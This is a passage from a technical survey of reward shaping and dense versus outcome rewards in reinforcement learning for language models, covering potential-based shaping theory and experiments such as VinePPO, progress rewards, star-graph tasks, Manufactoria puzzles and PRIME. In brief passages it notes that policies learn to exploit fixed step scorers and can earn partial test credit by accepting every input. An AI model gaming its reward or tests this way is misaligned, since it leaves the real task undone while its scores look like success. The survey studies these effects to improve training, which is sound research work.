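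The invoice bug shows why the potential must drop to zero at the end of an attempt. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a complete fix and 0 for anything else, with no discounting. The potential is the share of the twenty tests that pass, and none pass at the start. A policy that always stops with 17 tests passing collects 0.85 in bonuses along the way. If the potential drops to zero at the end, the last step takes back the 0.85 and the policy's total is 0. If the designer forgets to make it drop, the policy keeps the 0.85. A riskier policy that completes the fix in 40% of attempts, and otherwise leaves every test failing, would then average 0.4 in true reward and 0.4 in leftover bonus. Its total of 0.8 is lower than that of the policy that never fixes the bug.

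The potential must also stay fixed during training or change in a controlled way. Bahrpeyma describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) for potentials that change over time. The trainer must use the potential of one state as it was when the learner left it, and the potential of the next state as it was when the learner reached it. If the trainer stores old experience and later recalculates only the next state's potential with a newer function, the terms no longer cancel.

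Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the potential-based form is necessary in a limited sense. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other change may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows something more about the task. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular tasks. The original bonus in the walking example is harmless if each move closer earns less than about 0.57, because entering the goal then yields more reward than pacing in front of it. That limit depends on the goal's reward, and it falls to about 0.11 if that reward is 1. A designer who does not know such details can rely only on the potential-based form.

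More bonuses are safe when more is known about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that every non-trivial task has some safe bonuses that are not potential-based. The total of such a bonus may depend on what the learner does, as long as it never makes an inferior action score higher than the best one.

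### What shaping can speed up

Since the best policy stays the same, shaping can only help a learner find it sooner. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out where the help comes from for Q-learning, a method in which the learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each move. He compared a learner that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every estimate for state $s$. After a move that pays $r$, the sizes of their corrections are

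$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

These are equal, so the two learners make the same corrections from the same experience. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as nearly all such learners do.

A potential therefore works as a set of initial estimates. In the walking example, every action at distance $d$ starts with an estimate of $-d$. A learner that moves from distance 4 to distance 3 compares $0.95\times(-3)=-2.85$ with its estimate of $-4$ and raises its estimate for moving forward. If it steps back from 3 to 4, it compares $0.95\times(-4)=-3.8$ with $-3$ and lowers its estimate for moving back. It heads for the goal before it has ever reached it, whereas a learner with no bonus and all estimates at zero has to find the goal by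 chance.

Poor initial estimates can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks with a goal to reach. If the estimates start too low, the number of moves a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they start too high and the effects of actions are predictable, the number grows only polynomially, because the learner tries something new whenever an action turns out worse than estimated.

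The ideal potential is each state's optimal value, the average total reward that the best policy earns from there. The best action then always has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action averages below zero, so the learner only needs to look one step ahead. In the 20-step combination lock, a potential that rises after each right choice would supply the missing step rewards, but the designer would have to know the combination to write it. The theorem allows any potential, but the speed of learning depends on how much the designer knows about the task.

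Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid where only the goal gave a reward. When every value estimate started at 1 or at −1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the estimates started at zero, it learned quickly, but its behavior was unsteady for a while. Shifting the starting value by 0.01 fixed that.

Their explanation is that the first visit to an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting value of all the estimates. Suppose each move in the walking example has a reward of −1, the potential is minus half the distance, and the estimates start at zero. The first move toward the goal then earns a bonus of 0.575, for a net reward of −0.425, so the learner lowers its estimate of a good move.

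Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding the constant $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except the final ones, which raises the reward for every ordinary move by $b$. Here $b=1$ cancels the penalty for moving, so moves toward the goal look good again and moves away look bad. But the shift also lowers the potential of ordinary states by 20, so any move that ends the task gains an extra 20, whether it reaches the goal or a dead end. The theorem still holds because every policy's return shifts by the same amount, but the learner may first spend its time looking for any way to finish. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the shift less suitable for tasks with short attempts or with good and bad endings.

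Bahrpeyma finds that theory on how much easier shaping makes a task in general is limited and covers only particular constructions. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how engineered rewards affect sample complexity, the amount of experience a learner needs. Wiewiora proved the equivalence between shaping and starting estimates for estimates stored in tables. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate changes many others.

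### Why it cancels out when only totals count

In language-model training, the starting state is the prompt $x$. GRPO, in the simple form described earlier, adds up the rewards of each attempt, subtracts the group's average, and gives every token the result. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the end, shaping changes the score of attempt $i$ from $r_i$ to $r_i-\Phi(x)$. Its advantage is then

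$$\hat A_i'=\big[r_i-\Phi(x)\big]-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big[r_j-\Phi(x)\big]=\hat A_i$$

Shaping has no effect at all, however good the potential is, and eight failed attempts still have eight equal scores.

A designer could break the tie by leaving the final potential in place, so that each attempt keeps credit for the tests it passes. But this helps only because it changes the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the goal is unchanged.

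Potential-based shaping can affect training only if the algorithm gives credit step by step, and even then it may leave the average update unchanged. Some algorithms credit each action with the rewards that come after it. From step $t$ onward, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whichever action the policy takes at that step, and subtracting a number that does not depend on the action does not change the average update. It can make the updates less noisy if the potential predicts the final score well, since the algorithm then responds to the difference between the score and that prediction. The course notes *Reward Shaping* state the underlying fact that shaping does not change the advantage function, because it lowers the value of each action and the value of the state by the same $\Phi(s)$.

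Shaping therefore changes what an algorithm learns on average only while its estimates of future reward are incomplete. A Q-learner benefits because its early estimates do not yet include the deduction at the end that offsets the earlier bonus. An algorithm that scores each token partly with a learned estimate of future reward could benefit in the same way early in training. If an algorithm instead updates only after each attempt ends and counts every reward in full, the bonus and the deduction cancel, so shaping does not change what it learns on average.

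### Advantages are safe step rewards, Q-values may not be

Besides their theorem on fixed datasets, Jia and colleagues analyzed how a team can construct step rewards from final results if it can start rollouts from the middle of an attempt. To score a step, the team uses a reference policy $\mu$ to complete the attempt many times from just after that step, then averages the results. This estimates $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the average total reward that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\mu$ does the rest. Subtracting $V^\mu(s)$, the average total reward when $\mu$ acts from state $s$ onward, gives the advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$.

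Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a safe reward. If a policy $\pi$ earns $J(\pi)$ on average in the original task, then with $A^\mu$ as the reward it earns

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is the same for every $\pi$, the ranking of policies does not change. This is potential-based shaping in another form, with $V^\mu$ as the potential, because with no discounting the advantage equals the original reward plus the average rise in $V^\mu$ from one state to the next.

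The Q-function does not have this guarantee. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample, adapted here to a bug fix. An assistant first chooses between rewriting a function and patching it, then does the work carefully or carelessly. A careful rewrite is worth 1 and a careless one 0, while a careful patch is worth 2/3 and a careless one 1/2. The reference policy chooses the rewrite in the first step and is careless in the second, whichever option was chosen. The table shows what each first choice earns if the assistant then works carefully.

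| First choice | True total | Total with Q-values as rewards | Total with advantages as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Patch | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q-values as rewards, the assistant learns to patch and loses a third of the achievable reward. The first step's Q-value already includes the result that the careless policy would get in the second step, and the second step then adds its own result. Patching therefore earns 1/2 for a later result that never happens. Subtracting the value of the state before each step removes this double counting.

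Jia and colleagues note that using an estimated Q-function as the reward is common in language-model training, but they call it theoretically incorrect. Their counterexample shows that the practice can fail, but not how often it fails on real tasks. The guarantee for advantages also weakens when the estimates are inaccurate. The possible loss grows with the number of steps and with how poorly the rollouts cover the situations that the new policy reaches.

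Any reference policy leaves the goal unchanged, but some are far more useful than others. If the reference policy fails from every point in the task, its Q-values and advantages are all zero. On the 20-step lock with a random reference policy, a correct first choice raises the chance of success from about one in a million to two in a million, so a team would need millions of rollouts to detect the difference.

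### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

The guarantees so far concern which policies are best or how policies rank. They don't determine which policy a learner will have when training stops, and in several experiments safe bonuses helped little.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, examined a method that turns any advice into a potential learned during training. They found an error in the inventors' proof that the method preserves the optimal policy, and showed that bad advice could leave the learner with a worse policy. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, advice that favored moving right or down sped up learning. But when they added a correction that restored the guarantee, good advice no longer helped the learner learn faster. They proposed letting the advice bias the learner's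 choices directly at first, then fading it out completely.

Forbes and colleagues tested that approach and two potential-based ones on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent rarely scores without some extra reason to explore, usually a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This bonus isn't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged, and it can teach an agent to seek out danger because danger is novel. The three methods tested do have that guarantee, but none did better than the plain bonus. Two of them subtract the bonus later, and the third shrinks it to zero. Forbes and colleagues got better results with a method that alters the bonus only where it would change which action looks best. However, their proof covers an ideal version that uses the true values of actions, and a real agent has only estimates.

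The guarantee also covers only the reward the designer started with, so shaping preserves any flaw in the invoice tests.

The faulty scorer for the combination lock marks a wrong action as right at one step. If its scores are used as a potential, they can no longer give a failing sequence the highest total reward, because the end of each attempt cancels any bonuses the scorer gave. But the learner still has to try the true combination, and the bonuses keep steering it toward a different one.

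## Experiments on whether shaping can replace easier practice tasks

Several teams have tested whether bonuses can get a language model to start learning a task when it fails every attempt, or nearly every attempt, and the outcome reward is therefore almost always zero. Bonuses computed from the policy's own later successes did not help, because there were no successes to use. Bonuses based on test cases or a known solution sometimes helped. Easier practice tasks also worked, but only when they called for the same method as the hard task.

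### Scoring steps with rollouts

Two of the methods that failed had good records on ordinary math problems. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, started from PPO, a common training algorithm that uses a second network to predict how much reward a partial answer will go on to earn. They replaced that network with rollouts. A trainer can restart a language model from any point by feeding it the text so far, so VinePPO stops at the end of each step, has the current policy finish the answer $K$ times, and averages the results:

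$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$th completion and $R(\eta_k)$ is its outcome reward. If two of nine completions started just before a step succeed, and six of nine started just after it succeed, the step's advantage is 4/9, and every token in the step gets that score.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition math. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one. Each update took longer because of the extra rollouts, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy about 3 times faster for the small model and 1.5 times faster for the large one. PPO's prediction network was a weak baseline, since for most of the training it did little better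 than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take the rollouts from a different policy, which they call the prover. A step's score is the change in the prover's chance of finishing correctly. The update combines this with the ordinary outcome signal:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\,\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\,\big]$$

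Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\mu$ is the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress scores. Each step receives only its own progress score, so the scores do not cancel over the attempt the way potential-based bonuses do when an algorithm counts every later reward.

The prover has to differ from the policy being trained. A policy-gradient algorithm already estimates the policy's own advantages from outcome rewards, so adding them again leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. A prover that always fails or always succeeds gives every step a score of zero, because its chance of success never changes. Setlur and colleagues therefore want a prover of moderate ability whose ranking of steps does not conflict too much with the policy's.

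A simple way to get such a prover is to sample $K$ answers from the learner and keep the best. If a step raises the learner's own chance of success from 1% to 2%, then with $K = 4$ it raises the chance that at least one answer is right from 3.9% to 7.8%, a larger difference that is easier to measure. If the learner's chance is zero, however, the best of the four answers is still wrong.

Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on a competition math dataset. Adding progress scores raised test accuracy by more than 7 points over training with a learned outcome scorer alone, and the models needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach a given accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, although the learners soon overtook it. The trained policy also solved many problems that the starting policy had missed in 256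 attempts. But the training set included plenty of problems the starting policy could already solve, so the experiment did not test learning without easier tasks.

### A path-finding task with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, removed the easier practice tasks. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a center. The nodes are numbered, and the model receives a list of connected pairs, along with the center and the tip of one branch. It has to write out the path between them. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes. A person can solve it by starting at the tip and working back, because each node has only one neighbor closer to the center. Even a model that picked a branch at random and traced it accurately would be right one time in ten.

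Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, never produced a correct path on the hard graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with four methods, sampling five attempts per graph and rewarding only an exactly correct answer:

- GRPO without the division by the standard deviation;
- VinePPO, with three rollouts to estimate the value of each intermediate state;
- progress rewards, with the best of four answers from the starting policy as the prover and $\alpha=5$;
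- best-of-$N$ fine-tuning, which aims for at least one success among $N$ attempts and so should encourage variety.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero on new hard graphs. The two that use rollouts took about five times as long per update, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained them about five times longer. This didn't help, and neither did giving VinePPO more rollouts.

With the same code, all four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO needed fewer updates than GRPO. These results make a programming error an unlikely explanation for the failures on the hard graphs.

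VinePPO and progress rewards failed, as their formulas suggest they would, because every completion from every intermediate point was wrong. The estimated value was therefore zero both before and after each step, so the difference between the two was also zero. These methods provide dense rewards only when the policy, or a prover, sometimes succeeds.

Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning failed differently because it can change the policy even when every attempt fails. It lowers the probability of failed answers without subtracting the group's average. With eight attempts, its formula gives each failure a weight of about seven when the policy almost always fails. Prakash and Buvanesh found that the updates became so large that the model started repeating the same characters. They stabilized training by limiting the weights and penalizing large departures from the starting model, but the model still learned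 nothing about the task.

Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the progress-reward method better provers. One was a copy of the model trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Another was trained on an equal mixture of those easier graphs and the hard ones, and solved about 85%. With the best of four answers from these models as the prover, about 50% of step scores were non-zero early in training for the first model and about 60% for the second. The learner still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were poorly aligned with the learner, meaning they ranked its steps too differently, but did not test this directly.

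A non-zero score is also weak evidence that the score is useful. If the prover succeeds half the time with or without a step, and the trainer estimates each value from three rollouts, the two estimates will differ 69% of the time by chance. Prakash and Buvanesh used three rollouts in their main runs. Setlur and colleagues trained a network on a large collection of rollouts, which can average out some of this noise. In principle, accurate scores from a 65% prover should be enough, since a policy that always picked the step with the highest advantage would do at least as well as the prover. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the problem was the provers, the noise in their scores or the large weight $\alpha$ gave to those scores.

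### Which easier graphs helped

The same model learned the hard task with plain GRPO when the training set was changed to half hard graphs and half smaller graphs with five branches of five nodes. It learned to solve the smaller graphs first, then the hard ones.

Two other easy sets did not help. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in graphs with two branches of five nodes each, the model often explored two branches and then answered, which is enough for those graphs but rarely enough for a graph with ten branches. When they mixed in graphs with five branches of two nodes each, the model learned to look up a single connection and showed no sign of backtracking on the larger graphs. In both runs, the average reward leveled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the set and none of the hard half.

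Developers usually can't tell in advance which practice tasks will teach the right habits. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph. The average training reward rose to 1.0, and the model solved new hard graphs. They recommend including every available difficulty level so that the model can learn from whichever ones are useful.

Their 65% prover had trained only on the five-by-five graphs, yet it solved most of the hard ones. This suggests that the practice worked so well because the model could learn nearly the whole procedure from the smaller graphs and mainly had to repeat it for longer on the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh describe this as learning skills, such as following a branch to its end and then returning to the center. A model with these skills chooses among a few sensible actions instead of having to find a correct sequence of tokens by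 chance. Many hard tasks have no smaller version that exercises the same skills so completely.

### Rewards written from a known answer

Clay and colleagues reached a more favorable view of dense rewards. In their film-quotation experiment, they varied how likely the models were to produce the line before reinforcement learning began. Extra training on the line made it more likely in some copies of each model, and training against it made it less likely in others. Besides the sparse reward for the full line, they tried a dense one based on edit distance:

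$$r=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the target, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two. An answer that is half right therefore earns more than one that is entirely wrong.

They did the same with one problem from the AIME 2025 exam, which is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. The right answer is 117. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model read each attempt and checked for five milestones, such as factoring the equation and avoiding counting the point (0, 0) twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so later progress earned more credit. An answer of 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6, and the right answer earned 1. Attempts lost credit for repeating the same reasoning or leaving out the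 required answer format.

| Task and model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Math problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Math problem, same model after training against the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

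Dense rewards helped greatly in two of these rows and a little in a third. In every row where the model started at zero, it finished at zero. Clay and colleagues conclude that an accurate dense reward can teach behavior that the starting model has a negligible chance of producing, but in their successful cases that chance was between about one in 200 and one in 25. Their results are more consistent with the star-graph failures than their conclusion suggests.

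Under the dense reward, the suppressed math model's average reward still rose to about 0.6, although it gave the right answer in none of 128 test samples. An attempt earns about that much for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118, so the model may have learned nearly all of the solution and stopped just short of the answer it had been trained to avoid. Qwen3-8B's reward stayed flat on the film line, possibly because two unrelated English sentences can have slightly different edit distances from the target without either being a step toward it.

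Both dense rewards also required Clay and colleagues to know the answer. A developer who has the target sentence can train the model to copy it. When Clay and colleagues did this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its starting rate rose from 0.31% to 7.96%. Training with the sparse reward then raised it to 92.5%, compared with 7.0% for the dense reward without this preparation. But on the math problem, dense rewards on the unprepared model did slightly better (92.2%) than sparse rewards on a model prepared with the solution (85.9%).

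### Partial credit from tests

A developer can often write tests without knowing how to pass them. The tests for the invoice bug specify the right totals for various dates, but not which line is faulty. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of partial credit in DELTA, a collection of generated programming puzzles. One group of puzzles comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for these puzzles so that models could not have seen the solutions before.

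On one family of these puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with a reward only for passing every test led to no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed led to some early progress, but this stalled after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. A program can pass many tests without checking for the sequence, for instance by accepting every robot.

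Sun and colleagues succeeded by training on partial credit first and then switching to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each update used 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a correct program about every 13 updates. Partial credit therefore only had to raise the success rate slightly above zero for the pass/fail reward to have correct programs to reinforce. The team saw the same long plateau and sudden jump on HAS with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another company.

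This is the clearest case of added rewards raising a model's success rate from zero without practice on easier puzzles. The result did not carry over to PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose modestly and then leveled off, and no program passed every test.

Sun and colleagues also compared partial credit with a curriculum on HAS. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model reached near-complete success when the intermediate puzzles involved matching color patterns, but not when they involved treating the colors as binary digits and comparing numbers. The pattern-matching puzzles use much the same reasoning as HAS, so the right curriculum did as well as partial credit here, but it required knowing which family to choose.

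Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for small navigation agents that learn from scratch in grid worlds. In one grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With only the final reward, it succeeded in 2.3% of attempts at the end of training. With a reward function that the language model had revised up to three times using results from short trial runs, it succeeded in 97.6%, without practicing in smaller rooms first. The reward designer needed to know the subgoals but not the route.

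The added rewards were less reliable elsewhere. In a small room with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without them, 38% with the language model's first version and 54% after revisions. The key-and-door agents also had some chance of success from the start, because an untrained agent moving at random occasionally completes a short task. A language model that never traces a ten-node path correctly has no successes to learn from.

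### Hints and partial solutions

Easier practice has worked less well on realistic math problems than on star graphs. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems it almost never solved, then added 256 easier problems it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but it leveled off sooner and solved fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems it solved 60% of the time made the result even worse.

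Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of policy-gradient training to keep improving the model on problems that already earn reward and to neglect the others. They reproduced it with two problems, where adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem interfered less, but the model still needed many more updates than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

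Qu and colleagues had more success when they gave the model the beginnings of human-written solutions. During training, the model sometimes received the first part of a solution with an instruction to build on it, and sometimes only the original problem. It earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Compared with training on mixtures of easy and hard problems, this raised the share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about 13%. The model could also apply what it had learned when it was given no hint, which they credit partly to its habit of going back over earlier steps. On competition exams, it got up to 58% of answers right on a single attempt, compared with 48% before training.

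Supplying part of the solution in effect turns a hard task into an easier one. In the 20-step combination lock, a policy that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the trainer supplies the first 15 choices, it succeeds about once in 32. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes the length of the supplied solution as a continuous dial on difficulty, which the trainer adjusts to keep the success rate near 50%, where the learning signal is strongest. This method kept improving a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard math after plain GRPO had run out of problems that the model solved only some of the time.

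Other teams vary what the hint contains. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint only after every attempt at a problem has failed, and the hint is written by the model itself or by a stronger one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that a fairly small set of correct solutions can make such problems trainable if the model starts partway through them. The signal a hint creates is no use later if the model learns to succeed only with hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write hints that improve performance on the original question, given a reference solution and one of the learner's failed attempts.

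Worked solutions can also supply dense rewards. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) split them into steps. The model sees the problem and the first few steps, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the textual similarity between its step and the one in the solution. Training this way on 1,000 hard math questions improved a 7-billion-parameter model much more than training with outcome rewards did, while training it to copy the solutions made it worse. Using step similarity first and outcome rewards afterward, the same order as in the Manufactoria experiment, worked best. But the model also practiced from partway through each solution, so the gains could come from the step rewards, the easier starting points or both.

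In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) separate shaping from easier practice tasks by starting every attempt from the original problem. They extract the main intermediate results from one reference solution and reward the model each time it reaches another of them. An attempt that fails at the end keeps this credit, which it would lose under a potential-based bonus, so failed attempts in a group can have different scores. To protect the original goal, they give an attempt that reaches the final answer credit for every intermediate result, even if it took another route. They prove that the best policies are then the same as under the outcome reward, if some policy can reach the answer every time. If none can, training may again favor a policy that reliably gets partway over one that sometimes finishes.

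Their analysis also shows why the benefit grows with length. Suppose a task has $n$ intermediate results and the policy reaches each with probability $p$ once it has the ones before it. Under an outcome reward, the update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks as $p^{n/2}$. With $p=0.8$, going from 10 to 40 results makes the ratio about 28 times smaller. The same increase only halves the ratio if the reward for each whole attempt is the share of results it reached. On very hard math problems where outcome rewards made no progress, Fu and colleagues' rewards improved the model's success rate when it had a higher token limit.

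### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where the dense scores get their information. VinePPO's scores come entirely from the learner's successes, so when there are none, it has no reward to distribute among the steps. Scores based on edit distance, milestones, tests or reference solutions use information from outside the learner, and they can differ between two failed attempts. Except in the runs with stronger provers, Prakash and Buvanesh tested only dense rewards that depend on successes by the learner or its starting version. They conclude that dense rewards in general fail when the learner never succeeds, but the HAS puzzles are a counterexample.

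This account predicts when there will be a signal, and the experiments mostly support it. It does not predict whether following the signal leads to a complete solution. To be useful, a score has to keep rising through steps the policy can learn, up to a complete solution. Partial credit on PREPEND distinguished better programs from worse ones for a while, and the suppressed math model collected most of the available reward, but neither case ever produced a complete solution.

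The results with stronger provers on the star graphs fit the account poorly. These provers could solve most of the hard graphs, so their successes did bring in outside information, but training still failed. Noise and poor alignment are both plausible reasons. A simple test would be to reward the learner on the hard graphs for each correct node at the start of its path, a score with no sampling noise and no prover. If training then worked, the provers' scores would be the cause of the failure. If it still failed, the cause would be more basic, perhaps that the model cannot trace a branch at all. Running VinePPO on the HAS puzzles would also test the account, since by that account it should fail there until partial credit has produced some successes.

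Easier tasks and shaping also overlap, since both work when they contain information about the hard task. The five-by-five graphs and the pattern-matching puzzles contained such information, while two-branch graphs, binary-number puzzles and general math problems of moderate difficulty mostly did not. The advice to mix in everything available is therefore limited, because it rests on a set of graphs that happened to include some with this information.

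### How far the small tasks generalize

The star-graph experiments used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh expect larger models to hit the same barrier on harder tasks. The arithmetic supports this, because a model of any size gets no update when all its attempts receive the same score. It is less certain whether easier tasks would help as much, because researchers can generate puzzles of any size but can't choose the size of a real software fault.

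Clay and colleagues tested each model on the same sentence or problem they had trained it on. A rise to 92% on one exam problem shows that dense rewards can help a model find a rare solution, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would do better on other problems. Sun and colleagues used a stronger but still narrow test of learning, with 100 new puzzles from the same family as the training puzzles.

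A measured success rate of zero is also stronger evidence in some of these experiments than in others. No successes in 128 samples is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, while none in 10,000 limits it to about 0.03%. A model that succeeds 2% of the time can learn from outcome rewards if the trainer samples enough attempts, so a dense reward that only sped up its learning would appear to have made learning possible. The film-line results, at 10,000 samples, are better evidence of a near-zero success rate than those for the single math problem. The HAS puzzle results are also fairly strong evidence, since the model failed 128 times on each of 100 puzzles.

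The Manufactoria work is the closest match for the assistant that never fixes the invoice bug. The assistant's developer may have tests but no finished fix, and can first reward the assistant for the share of tests it passes, then only for passing all of them. If the success rate still stays at zero, as it did on PREPEND, the hint experiments suggest that it could help to pay someone to write one correct fix and have the assistant practice from partway through it.

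## Training runs that compare dense and outcome rewards

Jia and colleagues' theorem left open whether step rewards train a better language model than outcome rewards, even if final results carry much of the same information. Several teams have tested this by training copies of one model with different rewards. The models sometimes succeeded before this training began, so outcome rewards already worked. A program or another model supplied the dense scores. Dense rewards did better in most of the comparisons, usually because they gave each whole attempt a more detailed score. Fewer of the gains came from crediting individual steps.

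### Why DeepSeek trained R1 on outcomes

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with outcome rewards. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists three difficulties with step scores and reports that similar conclusions kept DeepSeek from using such scores in large-scale training.

A correct step is hard to define, because reasoning does not come divided into steps and a wrong step can still help by ruling out a dead end. The step scorer also has to change during training, because a policy eventually learns to exploit a fixed one, and retraining it normally requires new step labels. Building the initial scorer also takes many labels and a separate training stage.

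Outcome rewards are still common for tasks a program can check, as in Amazon's 2026 coding agent. But researchers have since found ways to train step scorers without step labels. Several developers, including the teams behind the open models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, have also adopted a much denser signal, in which a teacher model scores every token a student model writes.

### Step scores learned from final results

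Cui and colleagues estimate that scoring steps with rollouts, as VinePPO and progress rewards do, takes about ten times more rollouts for each step than sampling whole answers alone. Their own method, PRIME, needs no extra rollouts. It trains a second language model to tell correct answers from wrong ones, then uses that model's token probabilities as scores:

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

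Here $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the second model, the implicit reward model, assigns to token $y_t$ after the text $y_{<t}$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to that token, and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.05 in these runs. If the frozen model assigns a token a 20% probability and the reward model assigns it 40%, the token's score is $0.05\times\ln 2\approx 0.035$. If the reward model instead assigns it 10%, the score is about −0.035.

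Added up over an answer, the token scores give $r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, a score for the answer as a whole. The trainer adjusts the reward model to minimize

$$-\big[r_o\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-r_o)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\big]$$

where $r_o$ is the outcome reward and the function $\sigma$ turns the total score into a probability of being correct. Training therefore requires only final results. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this way of getting step scores, and adding a published set of step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

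In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts and a program grades them. The trainer drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, updates the reward model on the remaining answers, and then updates the policy with both the outcome reward and the token scores. The reward model starts as a copy of the frozen model, so every token's score is zero at first.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model this way and compared it with the same model trained on outcome rewards alone. After 240 rounds, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven math and programming tests, compared with 36.9% for the outcome-only run and 28.8% for the model before either run. PRIME scored higher than the outcome-only run on six of the tests, including MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, where it scored 78.2% compared with 73.2%. The two runs tied at 20.0% on AIME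 2024.

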